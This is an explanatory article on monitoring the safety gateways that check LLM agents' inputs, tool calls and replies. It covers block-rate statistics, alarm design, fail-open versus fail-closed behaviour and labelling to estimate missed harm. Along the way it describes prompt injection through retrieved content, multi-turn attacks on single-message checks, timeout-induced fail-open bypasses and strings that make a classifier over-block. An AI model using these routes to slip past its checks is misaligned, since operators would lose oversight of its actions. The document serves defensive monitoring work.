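# Monitoring an LLM safety gateway in production: block rates, leakage canaries, tool calls and audit trails

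## What a safety gateway decides and what it records

A safety gateway is software that sits between a large language model, its users and the tools it can operate. It checks each item that passes between them, such as a customer's message, a retrieved document, a request to run a function or a finished reply, and enforces a decision on that item. Companies use gateways to stop a support assistant from revealing another customer's address or cancelling a stranger's order. Many also want to prevent unsuitable replies, such as medical advice from a ride-booking assistant. The gateway uses one or more guardrail classifiers to judge whether an item breaks the operator's policy. A guardrail classifier can be as simple as a list of forbidden strings or as elaborate as a second language model.

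Monitoring a gateway means checking, on real traffic, whether those judgements are right. Ordinary server monitoring does not show this, because a gateway that lets a harmful request through returns no error and its response times look normal. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway that Uber runs for its customer-facing agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. The gateway logs every decision because failures usually lie in the meaning of the text, so healthy infrastructure is weak evidence that the decisions are right.

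### One request on its way through

Suppose, as an illustration, that a customer writes to a shop's support assistant: "Cancel order 123 and refund me."

The message first goes to the input check, which often receives less than one would expect. *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, Databricks' manual for its commercial gateway, says that the classifier receives only the text of the last user message. It does not receive earlier turns, images, tool data or the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). This keeps the check fast, but Databricks concedes that such a check cannot detect an attack that builds up over several messages. If our customer has spent six messages persuading the assistant that he manages the shop, the check receives only the seventh, which looks like a routine cancellation.

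By default, OpenAI's agent toolkit starts input checks at the same time as the model and its tools, so work may already be under way when a check blocks the request. Developers can make the check finish first, but this delays the response for every customer.

Next the assistant retrieves the order record and perhaps some product pages or old emails, which include text that nobody at the shop wrote. This text may contain a prompt injection, which makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Microsoft's documentation for Prompt Shields, a detector for such text, separates attacks that the user types from instructions hidden in a document, email or web page. A check that reads only the customer's message will miss the hidden kind. *MAS-Guard* (2026) therefore runs one detector on user turns and another on tool results. OWASP, a foundation that publishes software-security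 guidance, ranks prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications. The basic difficulty, as Microsoft (2026) observes in an analysis of one such attack, is that the agent cannot tell its owner's instructions from those an outsider inserted.

The model now produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, query a system or send data. Here it might be `cancel_order` with the argument 123. The tool-call check receives the function's name and arguments, and can confirm that the tool is on the permitted list and that the order belongs to this customer. It is much harder to determine why the model requested the cancellation. In the attack Microsoft analysed, the tool was approved, the database query ran under the analyst's own permissions and the data went to a server on the permitted list, so each action looked legitimate on its own.

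Gateways often have no tool-call check. The one that Pal and colleagues describe inspects the user's message and the final reply, but none of the actions in between. Microsoft's agent platform, Foundry, offers checkpoints for tool calls and tool responses as a preview feature, but they scan nothing until the operator configures them. An agent's settings in Foundry also completely replace those of its underlying model, so whatever the operator configured on the model may not apply to the agent. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) stress in *guardscope* that a gateway can check only the actions that pass through it; an agent that opens its own network connection bypasses it.

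The output check runs last, on the finished reply, before the customer sees it. It can block a leaked address, but it cannot restore an order that has already been cancelled.

### Kinds of check, and the three verdicts

Guardrail classifiers fall into roughly three families. Rules match strings, formats or permitted function names. Trained classifiers are smaller models trained on labelled examples to recognise things such as abusive language or known attack patterns. A language model used as a judge checks the item against a written policy. The judge handles nuance best but is usually the slowest. Brown, in *LLM guardrails*, a guide from the database company ClickHouse, puts rules at under a millisecond, trained classifiers at tens of milliseconds and judges at hundreds. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports the same ordering for robot-control agents: practically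 zero for pure rules, 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per task for a single call to a fine-tuned model, and about 8 to 23 seconds for designs that call a model repeatedly.

Judges can run faster than Brown's figure, though. Uber's engineers got a 30-billion-parameter judge down to a median of about 25 milliseconds or less per call, partly by having it emit a single word. The smallest model they tested was quick but approved only 49–67% of legitimate messages. The model they deployed approved 99–100% but let through 15% of a generic set of attacks, the worst result of the five candidates. They accepted this because the others turned away too many real customers or answered too slowly. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, derives the exact frontier between false blocks and misses for traffic that does not change, though any guarantee still depends on what the judge observes.

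Whatever the classifier concludes, the gateway turns it into a verdict:

- *Allow*: the item continues.
- *Block*: the item stops.
- *Escalate*: the item goes to a human, a stronger check or a weaker model.

In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a cancellation like our customer's escalates to a person. The run pauses before the tool executes, stores its state, and resumes when the person approves or rejects the call. *SafeHarness* (2026) escalates to a model instead. Its judge rates a tool call as safe, uncertain or unsafe, and an uncertain call goes to a second prompt, which asks whether the user's intent or an injected instruction caused it. Some products have further outcomes, such as redaction and retry in Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*. An item that continues after the gateway masks a phone number is best counted as an allow, with a note of the change.

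A gateway's verdict can also fail to reflect its classifier's output. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a deployed food-ordering agent with a language-model judge. The judge flagged a suspected bug in 125 of 220 test conversations, but the gate that issued the official pass or fail reported no failures. The gate was not connected to the judge's scores and reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few hard-coded assertions. It was a quality gate, but a safety gateway could have the same wiring fault.

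### When a check cannot run

Sometimes the classifier times out, the network drops, or the judge returns something that the gateway cannot parse. The gateway can then fail closed, which stops the item, or fail open, which lets it pass. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which keeps programmers from sending confidential material to coding assistants, fails closed on timeouts (ten seconds by default), unreadable answers, network errors and any decision word it does not recognise. It justifies this on the grounds that a leak is irreversible, whereas a false alarm merely annoys a developer. That is persuasive for source code but less so for a shop, which would lose customer service whenever the classifier was down. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a gate for robots controlled by language models, acknowledges that failing closed reduces availability and exempts a small set of emergency actions, such as stopping motion.

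Product names don't reliably show whether a product fails open or closed. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library calls the default mode "Fail-Safe", but in that mode a check that crashes returns the same value as a check that found nothing. The traffic continues, so the library fails open unless the developer turns on a stricter setting. Databricks fails closed in normal operation, but a check that breaks in its log-only trial mode silently passes items.

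A failed classifier can push the block rate towards 100% or towards zero, depending on a configuration flag. A log therefore has to distinguish prompts judged harmful from prompts that could not be judged, and it should record other refusals separately too. Uber's gateway rejects 2.1% of production prompts for being too long, before any classifier runs. Pal and colleagues also report a production false-block rate below 1%, which presumably excludes those rejections.

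### What goes into the log

Brown's sample of a typical verdict record contains the time, the name and stage of the check, the verdict, the classifier's confidence, the delay, the model, the application version and an identifier that links all events of one request. Soto, writing for the log-analysis company Splunk in *Splunking the LLM Gateways. Search Head Meets Prompt Head*, would add the user, the application, the policy version and any approval or exception.

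The policy version can matter as much as the model. On a benchmark that Uber's engineers built, a judge with only a general description of the agent approved 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked. A refined list of permitted requests cut this to 4.7% without any retraining, while false blocks stayed near 3.7%. An analyst whose log omits the policy version would see blocking change with no visible cause.

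The block rate also depends on which log it is computed from. Databricks' gateway records requests blocked by the input check in a usage table, but not in the table that stores requests and responses, because those requests never reached the model. A block rate computed from the request and response table would leave out every input block.

The unit of counting also matters, because one request can produce several verdicts. The block rate is usually defined as blocked items divided by all items checked in a period, and the allow and escalate rates are calculated the same way. Suppose the input check blocks two of 100 requests and the other 98 each pass five checks. The gateway has then blocked 2% of requests but only 2 of 492 checked items, about 0.4%.

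### What a block rate contains

Three quantities determine the block rate. The harmful share, *p*, is the fraction of traffic that truly breaks the policy. The catch rate, *r*, is the fraction of truly harmful items that the gateway blocks. The false-block rate, *f*, is the fraction of harmless items that it blocks. Harmful items that the gateway catches make up *p·r* of all traffic. Harmless items make up 1 − *p*, and the gateway blocks *f* of those. Hence

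block rate = *p·r* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

Suppose *p* = 0.5%, *r* = 90% and *f* = 0.8%. Of 100,000 items, 500 are harmful, and the gateway blocks 450 of them. It also blocks 796 of the 99,500 harmless items. That makes 1,246 blocks, a block rate of about 1.25%. Only 36% of those blocks are correct, even though the classifier is right about 99% of all items.

Benchmarks tend to hide this effect because a large share of their examples are harmful. About half of the messages in Uber's main test should be blocked, and 96.3% of the refined judge's blocks on that test are correct. If the judge had the same error rates on traffic that was 0.5% harmful, the identity implies that about 12% of its blocks would be correct.

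The larger trouble is that the operator observes only the left-hand side. Very different situations produce practically the same number, as these illustrations show:

| Per 100,000 items | *p* = 0.5%, *r* = 90%, *f* = 0.8% | *p* = 1%, *r* = 45%, *f* = 0.8% | *p* = 0.5%, *r* = 10%, *f* = 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items blocked | 450 | 450 | 50 |
| Harmless items blocked | 796 | 792 | 1,194 |
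| Block rate | 1.25% | 1.24% | 1.24% |
| Harmful items that get through | 50 | 550 | 450 |

The block rate depends on three unknowns: how much of the traffic is harmful, how much of that the gateway catches, and how often it blocks harmless items. If attacks double while the catch rate falls from 90% to 45%, the block rate stays flat, but eleven times as many harmful items get through.

An operator who knows *r* and *f* can calculate the harmful share as *p* = (block rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. When harm is rare, the estimate is sensitive to errors in *f*. In the 1.25% case, an operator who believes that *f* is 1.0% when it is really 0.8% will estimate a harmful share of 0.28% instead of 0.5%. The estimator fails when the gate never fires, because no formula can recover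 the true rate from zero flags. This happened in one batch of 100 conversations with the food-ordering agent, where Zhang and colleagues found 23 confirmed defects and no flags.

Practitioners disagree about what evidence monitoring should rest on. The gateway's own counts take almost no effort to collect, cover every item it checks and are available immediately, which is why Brown puts violation rates first among the metrics to watch and would alert on their drift. Pal and colleagues watch the same rates but use them only to pick cases for investigation, and argue that measuring error rates requires known labels or independent adjudication. That takes a lot of work, since in the 1.25% case a reviewer would read nearly 2,000 allowed items for every harmful one that slipped through. Honeytokens, which are planted data with no legitimate use, require far less reading because they raise an alarm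 when they turn up somewhere, but they reveal only the leaks that contain them. Others distrust the gateway's log and want records that someone else keeps. Toyoda and colleagues treat a gateway's decision records as claims and compare them with activity observed at the operating-system level. Some of the disagreement is about effort, but much of it arises because operators worry about different failures. A business that loses customers to false blocks has little use for a planted password, while a bank that suspects its gateway of missing whole channels needs evidence from outside the gateway.

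## The case for alarms on block, allow and escalate rates

Verdict counts are easy to collect and available immediately, and they cover every item the gateway checks. They can therefore show that a classifier has stopped working before a reviewer looking for missed harm has opened the first message.

For example, a gateway might check 10,000 requests an hour and normally block 1.25% of them, or about ten every five minutes. If the classifier starts allowing everything, the count drops to zero. A healthy gateway would block nothing in only about three in 100,000 five-minute periods, so the operator learns almost at once that something has broken, without labelling any data or knowing what attackers are doing.

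tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, a practitioner's essay, argues that teams think of the gateway as configuration, so they never give it the health checks, load tests and on-call instructions that the main model gets. It describes a typical result: the main model runs perfectly all night, but every request fails for forty minutes because the classifier timed out and some exception-handling code turned the timeout into a refusal. Providers of hosted classifiers also release new versions on their own schedule. The block rate can then change overnight although the operator has changed nothing, and a team that does not track it will probably go looking for the fault in its prompts.

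A large unexplained change in the block rate deserves an engineer's attention, even if the rate doesn't measure accuracy and a steady rate proves little.

### What to count

| Measure | Why watch it |
|---|---|
| Block, allow and escalate rates | A move in either direction can mean that the traffic, the policy or the classifier has changed |
| Timeouts, errors and skipped checks | These items have no real verdict, whatever happened to them afterwards |
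| Latency, especially of the slowest 1% of checks | Checks usually slow down before they time out |
| Length of the escalation queue and age of its oldest item | An escalation that nobody answers amounts to a block |
| Share of escalations in which the reviewer overturns the classifier | The nearest thing to a label that normal operation produces |
| Appeals, and retries after a block | Harmless customers who hit a block leave traces here |

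One total for each verdict is too coarse. In AWS's *Troubleshooting and monitoring Amazon Bedrock Guardrails usage with Amazon CloudWatch*, the example customer uses a single guardrail to filter hate speech and insults, catch talk of financial advice and mask card numbers, and there is no reason for these to rise and fall together. Suppose five of our gateway's 125 hourly blocks are for prompt injection, and these triple to 15. The total rises to 135, well within its normal variation. If we counted prompt injection blocks separately, 15 or more in an hour would occur by chance about twice in 10,000 hours. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* lists intervention counts that can be split in this way by type of policy, as well as by input or output and by guardrail version.

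Splitting the rate by policy version is useful because a new policy is supposed to change the rate. If the old and new versions run side by side during a rollout, the operator can compare them on the same day's traffic. Splitting by application and by tenant (a customer organisation that shares the gateway with others) also helps, because one new tenant with unusual traffic can move the total.

Language matters because classifiers vary in quality across languages. Microsoft trained and tested its filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in eight languages, and warns that quality may vary in others. French is one of the eight, but in *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, a customer reports significantly more false blocks in French than in English. This is one customer's experience, but a French-speaking business could check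 for the same problem in an afternoon if its logs recorded the language.

Errors and skipped checks are easy to miscount. When Microsoft's filter blocks a prompt, the caller receives an HTTP 400 error. When it blocks a reply, the caller receives a 200, the code for success, with a note that the filter stopped the text. If the filter is down or too slow, the caller also receives a 200, and the unfiltered reply comes with an error message in a separate field. A dashboard that reads only status codes would count that unchecked reply as a success.

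AWS's guardrail service throttles some requests, meaning it rejects them to limit load, and AWS counts these as neither invocations nor errors. An operator who divides errors by invocations could therefore see an error rate of zero while thousands of checks never ran. The count of model calls can't serve as the total either, because it leaves out throttled requests and those that fail input validation, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-runtime inference using CloudWatch metrics*. The safest total is the application's own count of the messages it received.

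Some refusals come from the model provider. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes safeguards on models that the company rates as High or Critical for cybersecurity. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend access, and requests then return the error code `cyber_policy`. If an application sends a separate identifier for each end user, only the user concerned may lose access, but without identifiers the whole organisation can lose it. Customers would then see many refusals that the operator's own classifier did not cause, so these refusals need their own counter.

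Operators need to set a latency budget as well as graph latency. In an example from tianpan.co, the first word of a reply is due within two seconds, and the output check takes 0.4 seconds in the slowest 1% of cases, which leaves the model 1.6 seconds. Teams often give the classifier less spare capacity than the model, so the classifier saturates first when traffic surges. Rising latency can therefore give the operator some warning before checks begin to fail.

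For escalations, the queue matters as much as the rate. For example, if 40 items arrive an hour and three reviewers can each clear 12, the backlog grows by four an hour and reaches 32 by the end of an eight-hour shift, even if the escalate rate stays the same. If reviewers overturn 60% of the classifier's suspicions, it is mostly sending them harmless items. A very low overturn rate is more ambiguous, because either the classifier is very good or the reviewers are confirming its suspicions without checking them. A median decision time of four seconds would suggest that they are not checking.

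Appeals badly undercount false blocks because, as tianpan.co observes, customers who hit one rarely file a ticket. They rephrase, retry or leave. Retries are more informative than appeals, and gateways can often log them already; Soto lists them among the event types in Splunk's gateway add-on. A useful measure is the share of blocks after which the same user gets a reworded request through within a few minutes. Those users include both frustrated customers and attackers who have found a wording that works, so someone still has to read a sample of the requests.

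### Requests, sessions or users

A count of blocked requests is hard to interpret without knowing total traffic. The summary cards in *Security Events*, the dashboard of the commercial product LLM Gateway, show total violations, violations in the last 24 hours, blocked requests and redacted requests. None of these is a share of traffic, so if blocks double, the operator has to look elsewhere to find out whether traffic doubled too.

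The choice of denominator can also reverse the impression a rate gives. In this illustration, our gateway's 10,000 hourly requests come from 2,000 users in 2,500 sessions:

| | 125 customers, one block each | One script, 125 blocks in one session |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests blocked | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Share of sessions with a block | 5% | 0.04% |
| Share of users with a block | 6.25% | 0.05% |

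The request rate is the same in both cases, but the first would worry the head of customer service, and the second calls for a rate limit on one account.

Per-user and per-message rates also differ at large scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These are prevalence estimates, not block rates, but the same gap arises in block rates because a user who sends hundreds of messages is counted if just one of them qualifies. OpenAI adds that small differences in measurement can significantly affect figures for such rare events. If an operator changes the definition of a session, rates from before and after the change are effectively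 not comparable.

For most gateways, it makes sense to base alarms on requests, because they accumulate fastest, and to show the number of users beside them to indicate how many people are affected.

### Four alarm rules

The simplest rule fires when a rate passes a fixed multiple of its usual value. *LLM security monitoring*, a guide from the website-monitoring company Enterno, recommends alerting at twice the baseline over five minutes, with the baseline taken from a normal week. (Its sample code actually waits until blocks reach ten times the stated baseline, so the multiple is evidently a matter of taste.)

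This rule is easy to explain to someone who has just been woken up, but how unusual a given multiple is depends heavily on traffic volume. Our gateway averages about ten blocks in five minutes, and chance alone will double that about five times a week. With a hundredth of the traffic, a single block would be ten times the baseline. With a hundred times the traffic, the gateway would average about 1,040 blocks with a standard deviation of 32, and a 90% increase would raise no alarm even though it would be far too large to be chance. The rule also never fires when the rate falls.

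A binomial control limit accounts for the number of requests. If each of *n* requests has the same probability *p* of a block, the number of blocks has a mean of *np* and a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). For 10,000 requests at 1.25%, the mean is 125 and the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.0125 × 0.9875), or about 11. *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)*, a software manual, sets the limits three standard errors either side of the centre by default, which here means about 92 and 158. Normally distributed data cross each limit by chance with probability 0.00135. From this, SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* derives a rate of one false alarm in about 370 observations, or one about every 15 days with hourly counts.

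An hour with 300 blocks is almost 16 standard deviations above the mean and clearly abnormal. An hour with 95 blocks is only 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, which is inside the limits, and a healthy gateway will produce a count that low about every two weeks. But it might also mean that a quarter of the usual blocks are missing.

The calculation assumes that items are independent, which Reynolds, writing about control charts for proportions, calls the usual assumption. Gateway traffic often violates it because blocked users try again. If blocks always came in bursts of four, the standard deviation would be about 22 instead of 11, and an hour with 160 blocks would be unremarkable. Operators can count each user once per hour, or estimate the standard deviation from the variation in past hourly counts.

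Control limits also waste information, since they treat every hour afresh. Seven slightly low hours in a row are much more suspicious than one. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the version for detecting a rise as

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + (*X*ₜ − *μ*₀) − *k*), starting from *C*₀ = 0

Here *X*ₜ is the latest count and *μ*₀ is its normal mean. The allowance *k* pulls the sum back towards zero while the count is normal, and the alarm fires when the sum exceeds a threshold *h*. Swapping *X*ₜ and *μ*₀ detects a fall instead. The best *k* is half the shift to be detected. A common default is half a standard deviation, for which Bourazas's table gives *h* = 5.07 standard deviations for one false alarm in 1,000 observations. For our gateway, *k* is then about 5.6 blocks and *h* about 56.

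Suppose that the block rate slips to around 1.1%:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 112 | 108 | 115 | 105 | 110 | 113 | 104 |
| Sum for a fall | 7.4 | 18.8 | 23.2 | 37.6 | 47.0 | 53.4 | 68.8 |

No single hour comes close to the control limit of 92, but the sum crosses 56 in the seventh hour. That is about the average delay for a shift of this size, whereas the control limit would take more than a day to detect it. For block counts, Bourazas also gives an exact binomial version of *k*. To detect a rise from 1.25% to 1.5% in samples of 10,000, the chart subtracts 137, almost exactly halfway between the two means, from each count. A control limit catches large, abrupt shifts immediately, so practitioners often run both charts together.

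CUSUM is quite sensitive to its assumptions. Bourazas shows that a chart designed for one false alarm in 200 observations gives one in 38 if each observation carries over half of the previous one's deviation. Gateway traffic surely has some carry-over, since busy or hostile hours tend to follow one another. The standard remedy is to predict each value from a model of normal data and run the chart on the prediction errors.

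A seasonal baseline is the simplest such model. It compares each hour with the same hour of the same weekday in recent weeks. Suppose a gateway handles 10,000 requests an hour and blocks 1% of them for 18 hours of the day and 2% for the six overnight hours, when most customers are asleep but scripts still run. A chart based on the daily average of 1.25% would trigger an alarm every night, when 200 blocks an hour is normal, but would miss a 50% daytime rise from 100 to 150 blocks an hour. A seasonal baseline would avoid both errors.

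Using an average of four past hours as the baseline introduces some smaller problems. The average has its own sampling error, which widens the standard deviation of the comparison from about 11 to 12.4. More seriously, a baseline that updates itself will absorb a slow decline, until a gateway that catches half of what it used to looks normal. A fixed reference period is worth keeping as well, to be replaced only when somebody has decided that the change was legitimate.

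### The cost of slicing

Each slice that an operator monitors from the catalogue above adds false alarms. Two applications, five languages and five policy categories make 50 slices. An operator who tests each of them every five minutes runs 14,400 tests a day. At a one-sided three-sigma limit, each test has a false-alarm probability of 0.00135, so the operator should expect about 19 false alarms a day, which is more than anyone will investigate for long. Testing for falls as well as rises doubles that number.

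For our gateway even that figure is optimistic, because it relies on the normal approximation. If the traffic splits evenly, each segment has about 17 items in five minutes and expects 0.2 blocks. The three-sigma upper limit is then about 1.6, so two blocks raise an alarm. This happens by chance in 1.9% of windows, causing roughly 270 false alarms a day. The lower limit is below zero, so a classifier that has stopped working and blocks nothing will never raise an alarm. At a block rate of 1.25%, a window needs more than 700 items before zero blocks falls below the lower limit.

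One remedy is to set the threshold by the number of false alarms that the team will tolerate. One false alarm a week across 50 segments means about one in 100,000 tests. For that rate, the exact binomial distribution puts the threshold at five blocks among 17 items, which is sensitive enough to catch a burst of attacks but useless for detecting small shifts.

Longer windows help with those, and are the only way to notice a silent segment. Over four hours, the expected count for a segment is ten blocks, so zero is strong evidence of a fault. But longer windows alone do not remove the false alarms, since hourly tests at three sigma would still produce about five a day.

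Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, written for ordinary web services, suggests pooling small services that can fail for the same reason. A gateway could pool languages that share one classifier. Google acknowledges that a pooled alarm may miss the complete failure of one member. If blocks stopped in one of our 50 segments, the hourly total would fall only from 125 to 122.5. Google also suggests adding artificial traffic, which for a gateway would be test requests with a known correct verdict. Successful test requests can hide failures among real ones, so it is better to count the two separately.

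Only urgent alarms should page an engineer. Google pages an engineer for fast problems and opens a ticket for slow ones. A sudden jump in the total block rate merits a page, but a drifting CUSUM in one language merits a ticket that can wait until morning.

### Putting check errors first

Acteon's *LLM Guardrails* describes a gateway that checks automated actions, such as outgoing messages, before they run. The gateway counts allowed actions, denied actions and failed checks. The document advises operators to page on failed checks first and to treat the block rate, which it calls the deny ratio, as secondary.

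If a gateway fails open, an attacker who can make the check time out, perhaps with an enormous input, gets past it without a verdict. Suppose 500 such requests join our normal 10,000. The gateway still blocks 125, so the block rate falls from 1.25% to 1.19% if failed checks count towards the total. That is too small a change to trigger any sensible alarm on the block rate, but the number of failed checks rises from almost none to 500.

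This is persuasive, but Acteon goes too far in suggesting that the errors alarm is the one that catches a real bypass. The alarm catches only bypasses that break the check. An attacker who fools the classifier gets an ordinary allow verdict, which doesn't raise the error count.

A threshold based on the proportion of failed checks is also safer than one based on errors per second. Acteon's sample rule fires above 0.1 errors per second, or 360 an hour. That is 3.6% of our gateway's checks, but on a gateway with 200 requests an hour, every check could fail without triggering the alarm.

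Google's method suits failed checks better than blocks, because a failed check is always bad, whereas a block may be what the operator wants. It starts from a service-level objective (SLO), a target for the share of events that go well. Suppose the target is that 99.9% of items receive a completed check over 30 days. Our gateway handles 7.2 million items in that time, so its error budget is 7,200 unchecked items. Google recommends a page when the last hour has used 2% of the budget, here 144 failed checks, and the last five minutes show the same rate of failure. The long window filters out blips, and the short one stops the alarm soon after the problem ends. Slower problems have longer windows, the longest of which opens a ticket when 10% of the budget is used in three days. A simpler alarm that fires whenever the error rate over ten minutes reaches 0.1% can go off 144 times a day on a service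 that meets its target.

Google advises against triggering an alarm only after the error rate has stayed high for a set time. With a ten-minute requirement, a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten never triggers an alarm, because each recovery resets the timer.

The budget works poorly on low-traffic routes. At ten requests an hour, one failure uses 13.9% of the monthly budget and pages someone immediately. That may be appropriate if the route handles refunds. Otherwise the operator needs a longer window or a looser target.

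### Failing open, failing closed, or choosing per route

The consequences of a failed check depend on whether the gateway then blocks the item (fails closed) or lets it through (fails open). Acteon argues for failing closed because an operator who installs a safety check presumably wants items to stop if the check has not happened, and because a gateway that fails open gives attackers a reason to break it. Its earlier versions failed open by default, but the developers have since reversed this. OpenAI similarly advises that agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions should fail closed when review is unavailable.

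The argument for failing open is that the service stays available when the classifier is down. For example, if the model works 99.9% of the time, the classifier works 99.5% of the time, and they fail independently, a service that needs both works 99.4% of the time. That is over four hours of downtime a month, compared with about 45 minutes for the model alone. If the check mostly catches rudeness, four hours without a support assistant may well do more harm than four hours of unchecked replies. Acteon accepts failing open for advisory checks on internal work, provided the operator writes the reason into the configuration.

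tianpan.co adds that attackers can exploit blocking too. It cites research in which strings of about 30 characters, planted in a shared prompt template, made Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier block more than 97% of the requests that contained them. The essay presents this as a weakness of failing closed, but that seems mistaken. The classifier in this attack is working and returns a definite verdict, so a gateway that fails open would block those requests as well. It is really an argument for an alarm on the block rate, which would leap.

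The two sides mostly have different traffic in mind, which is why tianpan.co recommends choosing per route, according to whether a missed block or a false outage would do more harm. This is surely right for a business like our shop. Product questions can fail open, but refunds and cancellations should fail closed, since a customer can wait an hour for a refund but the shop may never recover money sent to a fraudster. When the classifier fails, the gateway can also fall back on a simpler check, such as a list of forbidden strings or a smaller local model. This catches less, but an attacker who breaks the main check still has to get past the fallback.

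Whichever mode a route uses, the log should record both the failure and what happened to the item. Acteon's error counter rises by one whether or not the action went ahead, so the counter alone doesn't show whether failures are blocking actions or letting them through unchecked. Operators also need to know which mode is actually in effect. tianpan.co claims that almost no team does, because the behaviour usually comes from exception-handling code that nobody thought of as a policy. A new release can also change the mode, as Acteon's did. Operators can check directly by stopping the classifier on a test route and seeing what gets through.

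## The case for measuring the gateway's errors

None of these alarms goes off when the classifier misses a harmful request, because the gateway logs it like any other allowed request. Critics of rate monitoring therefore want operators to measure the catch rate and the false-block rate directly, which requires knowing the correct verdict for at least some of the traffic.

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on older comments from Civil Comments, a public dataset, and ran it on comments from 2017. The share of comments it flagged fell by only 0.11 percentage points, but the toxic comments it missed rose by 1.23 points, from about 6.5% to 7.7% of all comments. If the true share of toxic comments stayed the same, the classifier must also have flagged about 1.1 points more harmless comments, which kept the flagged share almost unchanged.

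Flag counts do sometimes reveal the problem. When the same researchers ran a classifier on hate speech collected to be hard to detect, misses rose by 13 points, but flags rose too, by 17 points, which would show up on a chart of flags.

Gradual decline is harder to see. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used one month of data from 2023 to train a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. They then left the detector unchanged, and over the next nine months the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. If, for example, 50 of our gateway's 10,000 hourly requests were jailbreaks, the same change would increase misses from one every ten hours to nearly three an hour. Hourly blocks would fall by fewer than three, which would be hard to notice because their standard deviation is 11.

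### How Uber checks its gateway's verdicts

Pal and colleagues describe the most complete version of this approach in production. Before Uber enforces a new policy for one of its agents, it runs the policy in shadow mode. The new policy evaluates a sample of live traffic alongside the active policy, but only the active policy's verdicts affect customers. Engineers then examine the items where the two verdicts differ.

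A disagreement between the old and new policies doesn't show which one is wrong. If the new policy would block 150 requests that the old one allowed, they may be attacks or legitimate use. Even when the policies agree, both may be wrong, because they run on the same model and can make the same mistakes.

To obtain labels, Uber gives a stronger model the conversation and a description of what the agent is meant to do, and asks whether the interaction is permitted. This judge does not see the gateway's verdict, so the verdict can't influence its answer. Independent reviewers then settle the cases where the judge and the gateway disagree, plus a sample of those where they agree. Without that sample, an attack that both models missed would never reach a reviewer.

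Uber also separates the examples engineers use to improve a policy from those they use to test it. Near-duplicates and variants of one attack campaign stay on the same side of the split, because a policy tuned on one wording of an attack would easily pass a test on another. A new policy must meet its thresholds on three test sets (unambiguous cases, attacks and sampled production traffic) before a human approves it for shadow mode. After shadow mode, it enforces verdicts on a limited share of traffic, and Uber restores the old policy if results get worse.

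Pal and colleagues report a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2% in production. Both rates are well below those on their benchmark. Production traffic may well be easier, because the benchmark deliberately includes hard cases, such as requests that would be legitimate for a different agent. But Pal and colleagues give no sample sizes or confidence intervals for the production figures, and do not say whether the 2% is a share of the messages the gateway should have blocked or of all messages.

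If 0.5% of messages are harmful, a gateway that blocks nothing still wrongly allows only 0.5% of all messages. On the stricter reading, which counts misses only among messages the gateway should have blocked, an operator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% needs at least 149 such messages with no misses. At a harmful share of 0.5%, reviewers would have to label about 30,000 random messages to find that many. Uber's gateway also rejects harmless requests that fall outside an agent's job. These are presumably more common than attacks, so Uber would probably need to label fewer messages.

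### What labels cost, and how to weight them

False blocks take little work to measure. In the earlier illustration, the gateway blocks 1,246 of 100,000 items and lets 50 harmful ones through. A reviewer who reads 400 of the blocked items will find about 144 correct blocks, or 36%, give or take five percentage points.

Missed harm takes far more work to measure. The 50 missed items are about one in 2,000 of the 98,754 allowed ones, so a random sample of 2,000 has a 36% chance of containing none. If the reviewer finds exactly one, the 95% confidence interval for the total is about 1 to 275 missed items, which puts the gateway's catch rate anywhere from 62% to 99.7%. To estimate the number of misses to within 20%, reviewers would need to find about 96 of them. That means reading about 190,000 allowed items, which would take almost 1,600 hours at 30 seconds each.

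A judge model can reduce the number of items reviewers have to read. Suppose it flags 80% of the harmful items that the gateway missed and 1% of the harmless ones that the gateway allowed. The judge would then flag 40 harmful and 987 harmless items. Since 96% of these flags would be wrong, the operator couldn't report them as gateway errors, but reviewers could find most of the missed harm by reading about 1,000 items.

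They still need to look at the other 97,727, where the judge missed ten harmful items. The usual method is stratified sampling, which divides the traffic into groups (strata), samples each at its own rate and weights the results accordingly. If stratum *h* contains *N*ₕ items, and reviewers label *n*ₕ of them and find *m*ₕ harmful ones, then

estimated misses = Σ *N*ₕ · *m*ₕ / *n*ₕ

Here is how 2,000 labels might be spent:

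| Allowed items | Number | Labelled | Harmful found | Each find represents | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge would have blocked | 1,027 | 350 | 14 | 2.9 | 41 |
| Judge would also have allowed | 97,727 | 1,650 | 0 | 59.2 | 0 |
| Total | 98,754 | 2,000 | 14 | | 41 |

The estimate of 41 misses is reasonably close to the true 50. Without the weights, applying the rate of 14 finds in 2,000 labels to all the allowed traffic would give an estimate of 691.

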